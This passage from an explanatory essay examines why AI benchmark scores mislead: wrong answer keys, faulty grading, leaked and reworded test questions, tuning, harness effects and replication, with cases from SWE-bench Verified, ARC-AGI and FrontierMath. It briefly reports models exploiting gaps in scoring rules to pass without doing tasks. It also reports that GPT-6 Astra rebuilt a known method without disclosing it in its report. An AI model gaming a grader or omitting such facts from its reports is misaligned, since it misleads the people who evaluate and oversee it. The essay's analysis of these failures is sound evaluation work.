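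On the corrected exam, the scores of leading models rose by about 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43%. The models stayed in the same order, so the original exam had ranked them correctly but understated what all of them could do. The size of the rise is somewhat uncertain because the team used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions. This may have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

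If a fifth of the answers in the exam's answer key were wrong, a model that solved every question would score about 80%. The top score of 44.7% in April 2026 would have been more than half of that maximum.

An audit that checks only suspicious questions does not measure a benchmark's overall error rate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The auditors checked about 1,000 flagged questions and found a wrong key in 23.8% of them. In 65.4%, the key was right and the majority of models were wrong, so agreement among models is a reason to check a key but not enough to justify changing it.

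Fixing one benchmark may not remove its errors from others, because the makers of new tests often reuse old questions and their answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong answers in current benchmarks to older datasets. The study uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, to look for faulty questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3% of the others.

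Faulty grading can have the same effect as a wrong answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, as graded in one widely used test suite. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because of faulty grading. Akhtar and colleagues cite a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, so a plateau in scores there would be partly due to the benchmark.

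Grading errors can also raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that τ-bench, a test for AI agents, counted some empty responses as successes. Such errors can make a test look saturated while models still fail many of its tasks.

Some evaluators allow for errors they haven't found yet. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an earlier analysis of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI assumed a 10% error rate, although it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

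An estimated ceiling can also be too low. A post on New York University's website suggested using the rate at which experts agreed on GPQA's answers, 74%, as the test's ceiling, because questions without agreement probably contain mistakes. But experts may also disagree because a question is hard. Models now score 96% on GPQA Diamond. Diamond is a selected part of GPQA, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who had applied the 74% limit to it would have dismissed much of the later progress as noise.

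### When a saturated test means a solved task

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a test is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, saturation can mean that the task is solved. Saturation is a problem when models get similar scores only because the test is too small, too narrow or too noisy to reveal their remaining weaknesses. If the railway company's test is valid and several models score close to 97%, the company can let the models read timetables, and its next test can cover cancelled trains instead of harder timetable questions.

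## Leaked questions and held-out tests

A score near a test's ceiling is evidence of ability only if the model got it by doing the tasks. Models can also gain points because they have seen the answers, because their developers trained them for that kind of test, or because the grader accepts invalid solutions.

### What each shortcut does to a trend

Close copies of a benchmark's tasks in the training data can cause contamination, as can the tasks themselves. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the railway tasks without having seen them and has memorized the answers to 20 of the 200. It would have solved 12 of those 20 anyway, so it gains eight tasks and scores 64%.

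The effect on a trend depends on which models have memorised the leaked answers. If the next model can solve 80% of the questions and has memorised the same 20 answers, it scores 82%. The measured rise is then 18 points instead of 20, so progress looks slightly slower than it is when both models have memorised the same answers. If only the later model has memorised them, the measured rise is 22 points. If ability hasn't improved but the later model has memorised 80 answers, the score still rises from 60% to 76%.

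A developer can also tune a model for a test's format and topic without using any of its tasks, for instance by training it on thousands of home-made timetable questions in the same layout. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The model does get better at such questions, so the trend rises smoothly, but the trend overstates progress in planning journeys. Some tuning makes scores more accurate, though, because a model that can read a timetable but answers in the wrong format scores lower than it should.

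If the scoring rule has gaps, a system can pass without doing the task. Stronger models are often better at finding these gaps, which can make progress look faster than it is, and scores may drop suddenly when testers fix the rule. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't solve this problem.

### How testers look for leaks

The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Most developers of frontier models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely do this. The search also misses questions that have been paraphrased or translated.

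Both problems came up with Soofi S, an open language model that a German consortium released in July 2026. The consortium had meant to train the model on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks to teach it their formats. But the public copy of GPQA stores all its test questions under the label "train", so an automatic selection included them too. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), outsiders found the reworded questions, some translated into German, because the consortium had published its data.

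During training, the model's score on the affected GPQA tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4 points. Scores on other tests rose similarly, so the curve showed no sign of the leak. When the consortium dropped GPQA from its evaluation, the ranking of the 16 models in its comparison did not change.

Testers who can't see the training data can still look for leaks by checking whether a model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only general training and aren't yet assistants, reproduce complete questions and answers from public benchmarks. Giving no credit for those tasks lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This correction can remove too much credit, because a model might have solved some of the tasks anyway. It also misses leaked tasks that helped a model but that the model can't recite.

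An AI agent with a search engine can find a test's answers online, even if it never saw them in training. Scale Labs found that such agents came across the answers to about 3% of the questions on three benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Testers can prevent this by blocking the sites that host the answers.

Another check is to change a task's surface details, such as names, numbers or wording, while keeping the solution the same. If a model does much worse on the altered version, it may have memorised the original. But the changes may have made the task harder or less clear, and a model trained on many reworded copies may pass the check easily.

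Testers can also compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A lower score on the later tasks suggests that the earlier ones leaked. It could also mean that the later tasks are harder, or that they ask about events the model couldn't know about.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show in *Test of Time* that the opposite mistake is also possible. They had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did about two points better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the team instead blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, the three models it tested mostly did worse after the cutoff, by up to about two points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had also done clearly worse on LiveCodeBench programming problems from after their cutoffs, but the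 drop disappeared when the team reworded the problems.

So the absence of a drop doesn't show that a test is clean. It is less clear how much an undetected leak affects scores. If rewording stops a model from recognising what it has seen, the leak may not help it much on the reworded questions. Training experiments could test whether reworded material can still raise scores.

### From GSM1k to reworded copies

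Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI tried a more demanding check in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They built GSM1k, a completely new test designed to match GSM8K, an older set of mathematics word problems. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K problems and being told how many steps to aim for. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 survived the checks and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

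The new test had to be as hard as the old one, because harder questions could also lower scores. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k. With 1,205 problems and a score near 90%, the 95% confidence interval is less than two points either way, so a drop of that size isn't due to chance. Almost all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The frontier models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both tests. Even the affected models could do more than repeat memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but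 still solved more than half of the new problems.

Memorisation explained only part of the drops. Giving the text of GSM8K a higher probability is a sign that a model has seen it. Models that did so tended to lose more points, but the correlation was modest (0.36), and one of the worst affected models gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

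GSM1k was good evidence that frontier models hadn't simply memorised GSM8K. It was weaker evidence against tuning, because a model tuned for GSM8K-style problems would also do well on new ones.

A later study, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), shows how large this blind spot can be. The researchers trained Olmo 3, a small model whose training data is public, on copies of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its score rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half, and to 87.3% on the half it had never seen. Reworded copies worked about as well as exact ones. Testing the model on new mysteries in the same style would therefore not have revealed the contamination.

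On TrueDetective, a different collection of mysteries, the model stayed at about 28%, which suggests that it had learned to do MuSR rather than to solve mysteries in general. But TrueDetective is much harder, so a small model could improve somewhat without gaining points there. Training on reworded copies of beginners' programming exercises from the MBPP benchmark did improve results on a different programming test, raising the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

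Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for copies of test questions already in Olmo 3's training data. They searched 1% of the general data and all of the data from later stages, comparing texts by meaning rather than wording. They found exact copies of about half of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and reworded copies of 77.5% of 468 competition programming problems. The second figure falls to 28.4% if only the closest match for each problem counts. A language model decided what counted as a copy.

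Olmo 3's ZebraLogic scores give a rough idea of how much a leak can matter. The model scored 18% after one stage of training, 28.4% after the next and 32.9% after the last. The team found copies of the puzzles in the last stage's data but not in the data for the stage before it. About ten of the fifteen points gained came in the stage where the team found no copies, so at most about five came from the leak.

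To test a realistic level of contamination, the team trained the model on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded copies of 125 MuSR mysteries. It scored 66.4% on those mysteries, compared with 50.0% on the whole test for a model trained only on clean examples. It scored 54.4% on the other 125, close enough to 50.0% that the difference could be chance. A second model, Qwen3, gained 12 points on the mysteries that had copies in its training data and nothing on the rest. This level of contamination may be too high for most tests, because the team based it on MBPP, whose short exercises many people are likely to write independently.

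Clean training alone raised Olmo 3's score from 42.8% to 50.0%, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of contamination by including gains from ordinary practice at answering questions. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that recent benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory. They can't say how large the shallow part is for frontier models, whose training data is larger and secret.

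### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was the best-known measure of progress in AI programming for about a year and a half. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

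The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unclear problem descriptions and unfair tests. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major release. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February. OpenAI had examined the 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%,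 the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge couldn't solve any of them, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to it.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version where that setting had appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of the human-written fix for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

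Unfair tests make models look worse than they are, and exposure to the tasks makes them look better. OpenAI's evidence shows that exposure happened and helped on some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points it added. The evidence is therefore too weak to support OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming.

Scores have since passed 84%. In May, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on "SWE-Bench", probably the Verified version. If so, the model passed more than 50 of the roughly 82 faulty problems. It may have remembered the fixes, used its knowledge of how programmers name things to guess what the tests required, or solved problems that the reviewers had judged too harshly. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. Import AI still called the benchmark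 a reliable proxy for coding ability, more than two months after OpenAI dropped it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found some leaked material there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### A discovery the models hadn't seen

Evaluators can avoid leaked answers by setting a problem that people solved only after the model's training ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test from Epoch AI. The researchers chose SDPO, a recently invented training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

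GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's method slowed training, so the 15% figure compares results after similar training times. A more generous reading gives 35%. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Epoch AI excluded those gains.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out while the researchers were still writing up the results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention this in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so SDPO was hard to carry out even when the idea was known.

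Owen and Bye believe Astra's score, which was higher than Sol's 15%, came mostly from memory. If they are right, a chart of the two scores would exaggerate how quickly models are getting better at making discoveries. A test like this is held out only for models trained before the answer was published, so each new generation of models needs a test based on a new discovery.

The test may also understate what the models can do. It compares them with a single human idea that the researchers chose because it had worked, and leaves out the many ideas that human researchers try and abandon. A score of 15% is therefore weak evidence of how the models compare with a typical researcher who has the same budget. One invention is also a very small sample of AI research.

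### Degrees of "held out"

A held-out test is one whose tasks the developer could not have used in training or tuning. In practice, testers apply the term to tests with varying levels of protection.

| Level | What it rules out | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: anyone can read the tasks | Nothing | Leaks and tuning | Low |
| Semi-private: unpublished, but testers send the tasks to developers' servers | Accidental copying from the web | A developer keeps the tasks it receives | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
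| Private: the tasks never leave the testers' computers | Any use of the tasks by the developer | Tuning for similar tasks | Testers must run the model themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
| Written after the training cutoff | The new tasks being in the training data | Older tasks that are nearly the same | Constant writing, with difficulty that may drift |
| No known answer | Copying a known answer | A forgotten solution in old literature | Difficult grading and few successes |

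Many tests that people call private are semi-private by this grading. Scale AI did not put GSM1k online during the study, but it had to send the problems to developers' servers to test models such as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers would train on these problems, but kept a few extra ones back in case they did.

Problems with no known answer give the strongest protection against copying, so solutions to famous open conjectures are very good evidence. But some Erdős problems listed as open turned out to have old, overlooked solutions. Open problems are also hard to use as an exam, because nobody knows in advance how difficult each one is or whether it has a solution.

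Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers or leaked questions. They found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions, and they found the leak in Soofi S because they could read its training data. GSM1k's makers promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, which would let outsiders inspect it, though late.

Another compromise is to publish only some of the tasks. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones. Models got 68.3% of the public questions right and 72.0% of the held-out ones. *AusClinBench* notes that this comparison doesn't test for contamination, which would require a unique marker text in the files or a published digital fingerprint of the held-out questions. The two figures are still a useful baseline, because if later models do much better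 on the public questions than on the held-out ones, the public questions have probably leaked.

Artificial Analysis moved to mostly private data in October 2026, with version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Five of the nine tests are private and make up 60% of the score. Public tests such as GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench are now on its list of legacy evaluations. The change makes accidental leaks less likely, although testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers still requires sending the questions there. Readers must also trust the firm's answer keys for the private tests.

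One of the five private tests requires changes to open-source software. If programmers have already made the same changes in public, a model could have seen the solution even though the task is secret. Keeping a test private doesn't stop developers from tuning models for it either, and private tests seem to saturate about as fast as public ones. Lambert writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to make meaningful tests of the best models.

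Progress looks fast on at least one test that developers haven't seen, which is evidence against leaked tasks being the main cause of rising scores. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models design experiments in AI research, using eight unpublished tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Eight tasks is a small sample, and tuning may account for part of the result, since developers have strong reasons to train their models for AI research, but copies of the tasks on the web can't account for it.

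## Independent replication and test conditions

Even when a test's tasks are secret, a model's score can depend on the software around it. In September 2026 the nonprofit ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unpublished puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with one set of software and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores are correct, so anyone who wants to check a score has to know how the testers produced it.

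### Four ways to repeat a result

An independent replication is a repeat of a result by someone with no stake in it. Suppose the railway company announces that a model got 150 of its 200 tasks right, and an outsider wants to check.

The easiest check is to regrade the model's saved answers. This catches wrong answer keys, faulty grading programs and calculation errors. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error in its statistical analysis that had affected published measurements, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Regrading can't show whether the saved answers are typical, because the company may have kept the best of several sets.

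An outsider can check a company's reported score by rerunning the same model on the same tasks with the same harness. A much lower score suggests that the first run was lucky, that the company didn't report all its settings, or that it tested a different version of the model from the one on sale. But if the model has memorised leaked answers, they will inflate its score in the rerun too.

Rerunning the model with a different harness shows how much the score depends on the surrounding software. The score may fall because the original harness supplied part of the solution, or rise because the original harness limited what the model could do.

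Testing on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty catches leaked test questions and narrow tuning, as GSM1k did for school arithmetic. This is the strongest kind of replication and usually the most expensive, but it doesn't replace the others. For example, a grading program that wrongly rejects the answer "a quarter to nine" will make the same mistake on the new tasks.

Few testers are completely independent. AI labs donate to ARC Prize, which tests their models. In its testing policy, ARC Prize states that donors get no influence over tests or publication, and that staff with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. It also commits to publishing replays of its test games. The replays are better protection than promises because outsiders can use them to check the scores.

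### Why one model has many scores

Memory is one reason that scores differ. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

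OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the main point has independent support because ARC Prize later found an even larger difference when it ran GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, in reply to OpenAI, said it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

A harness can also contain human knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes harnesses that researchers built with three of the public games in mind. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the screen and carry out a good strategy, but not that it could have found the strategy alone.

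More computing usually helps, though often less than people expect. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test within a $10,000 limit. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, cutting its failures by about half. A tight budget can make a model look weak. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts a task as wrong if the model could not produce a full set of outputs for any reason. After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) to do its work.

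The number of attempts matters most when a model is inconsistent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, it scores 50% with one attempt per task, 58% if testers count the better of two attempts, and at most 67% with any number of attempts.

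Picking the best complete run raises a score less than picking the best attempt on each task. If a model has an independent 75% chance of solving each of the 200 railway tasks, its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The best of ten runs would average nearly 80%, while picking the best of ten attempts on each task would give almost 100%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues disclose in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they played each public game with one model, replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score. This selection rule can only raise the total. It also relies on a score for the first attempt, which a user with a new problem wouldn't have.

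### METR's two evaluation systems

Harness effects are often much smaller than in the ARC games. When METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports each result as a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

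| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The confidence intervals for these horizons overlap heavily. GPT-4o's interval is 4.2 to 18.1 minutes on Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes on Inspect. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about which tasks are in the test. Both systems used the same tasks, so METR removed that uncertainty by comparing each model's results task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. If the systems were equivalent and the five comparisons independent, two or more significant results would occur only about 2% of the time.

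Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 34% longer on Inspect than on Vivaria, but its task scores did not differ significantly between the two. A long horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, so it can change a lot even when the average success rate barely does. The differences also nearly disappeared when METR ran three of the models on a larger set of tasks, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

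METR concludes that the change of software explains little of the revision to its estimates. The change could still make progress look faster, because GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, had a time horizon about a third shorter on Inspect, and lower scores for older models make the trend steeper.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95.8%

Each task in the first two ARC-AGI tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might depend on symmetry, or on which shapes lie inside others, but never on language or specialist knowledge. People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, which combines several rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two ordinary people.

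*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3 in May 2025. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Almost all of the rise happened in the fourteen months between May 2025 and July 2026.

ARC Prize itself suspects that part of it came from training on similar puzzles. A model can write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the correct ones, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, used ARC's number code for colours ("Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)"), although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its code. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much that raised its score.

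A yearly contest provides a check that doesn't depend on the labs' servers, because entrants must submit a program that runs offline on hidden tasks with limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available language model, four modest graphics processors and twelve hours.

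These results make it unlikely that leaked answers explain the rise. They are weaker evidence on whether tuning explains it, because the entrants built their systems specifically for ARC. Frieder credits many separate choices in design, training and computing, none decisive on its own.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones to weaken the effect of training on similar games.

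The score measures how few actions a player needs. The score for each level is a human baseline divided by the model's number of actions, squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, at human efficiency, would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.5%, so models seldom got even that far.

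The 100% score for humans means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would finish every game. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. In the standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and has to write down whatever it needs to remember. The other harness, the provider adapter, lets a model use its developer's features for keeping its reasoning and summarising long histories. The figures below come from ARC Prize and Faisal. For Claude Fable 5.2, the adapter figure is 97.7%, which is unlabelled in ARC Prize's results table but can't be the standard score.

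| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness affects GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort does. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels, and oddly it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less than the 62.7% run in the standard harness, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

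### Which score answers which question

The standard harness is better for ranking models, because they all work under the same conditions and their scores are still far apart. With adapters, all four models in the table score above 97%, so the same games are close to saturation there but still useful in the standard harness. The set-up also affects which model comes out ahead. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two with the adapter.

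The adapter score better predicts what a customer can get done, since developers provide those features with their models. It also allows a direct comparison with people. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. It counts the result as human parity but does not call the model a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

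Some claims about the speed of progress mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol earned its score in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The fair comparison still shows a rise of 55 points in under two months.

Even this fair comparison may exaggerate how sudden the change was. Sol's score on the public games had nearly tripled when OpenAI fixed its memory, so Sol already had some of the ability in July, but the standard harness didn't reveal it. TNW also mentions that Claude Opus 5, a July model that scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. That harness may include strategies that people designed for these games. Still, the two cases suggest that models had learned much of what the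 games require before their standard scores reflected it.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. No earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test.

Chance can't explain the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They are roughly 19–32% for OpenAI's score, which probably came from a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and 7–14% for Epoch AI's, which came from a version with 290. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more compute or a different set of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize.

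OpenAI had said that the 25% came from settings that used a large amount of computing power, and its December chart also showed a lower score close to the one Epoch AI later measured. The announcement was accurate about an expensive system that nobody could buy, but it misled people who took the higher figure as a forecast for the product.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was preparing a separate set of problems to which OpenAI would have no such access. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The separate set was needed because a rerun on the same problems couldn't have shown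 whether OpenAI had trained on them.

The episode is a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics now. TNW reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's own comparison listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 83% on FrontierMath.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants this way before it released Llama 4.

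If all 27 variants were equally good and the ratings had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it was. Singh and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names, and the two copies ended up 17 points apart.

They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the votes, while 83 open-weight models had received less than a third between them. Training on such data improved a model's results by up to 112% on a related test.

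Chatbot Arena's operators replied that the policy was public and open to all developers, that private testing helps developers learn which variant people prefer, and that the paper's simulations were unrealistic. They also objected that the 112% figure came from an automated test, ArenaHard, not from votes on their site.

The reply is partly right. If the variants really differ, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and new votes after release will gradually correct a lucky rating. But both points hold only if the developer releases the variant that earned the rating. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that differed from the public one. A growing number of variants can also distort a trend. If a developer tests three variants one year and 27 the next, its best rating will rise even if its models don't improve.

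### What a reproducible report must state

A useful report on the railway test might read: "On 10 June, we ran the 3 June version of the model once on each of the 200 tasks in version 2 of the test. It had a calculator, no web access and up to 20,000 tokens per task. It got 150 right. Four runs stopped early, and we counted them as wrong. We had tried two other prompts on 20 practice tasks and made no other full runs. The company that built the model paid for the test." A public file would contain the prompts, code, answers and costs, so an outsider could regrade the answers or repeat the run, and would know what to change to test another harness.

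Even careful testers run benchmarks differently. METR runs each task six times, while ARC Prize uses a single run, so small differences between models in ARC Prize's results are less reliable. ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in its published table cost more than $17,000, which matters when comparing Astra with a model that stayed under the cap.

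Reports should also record later changes to published scores. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Fortune found that five figures in the announcement had changed, TNW reports. Astra's rate of made-up answers was changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a security test doubled to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Some of the changes favoured competitors, and scores often change in the hours before a launch as testers settle the configuration and grading. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI suggested to Fortune that a company revising a published score should say what changed.

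## Small and selected sets of tasks

Even a score that outsiders have reproduced exactly can mislead if the test has few tasks or if its makers chose the tasks in a way that produces a steep rise in scores.

### Sampling error

Suppose the railway company can afford only 50 tasks, and a model gets 40 of them right. The company wants to know how well the model handles timetables in general, so it treats the 50 tasks as a random sample of all the tasks it could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics that follow from this assumption, and much later work builds on them.

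The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value by chance, is √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 50 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, in each direction, so it runs from 69% to 91%. Halving its width would take four times as many tasks.

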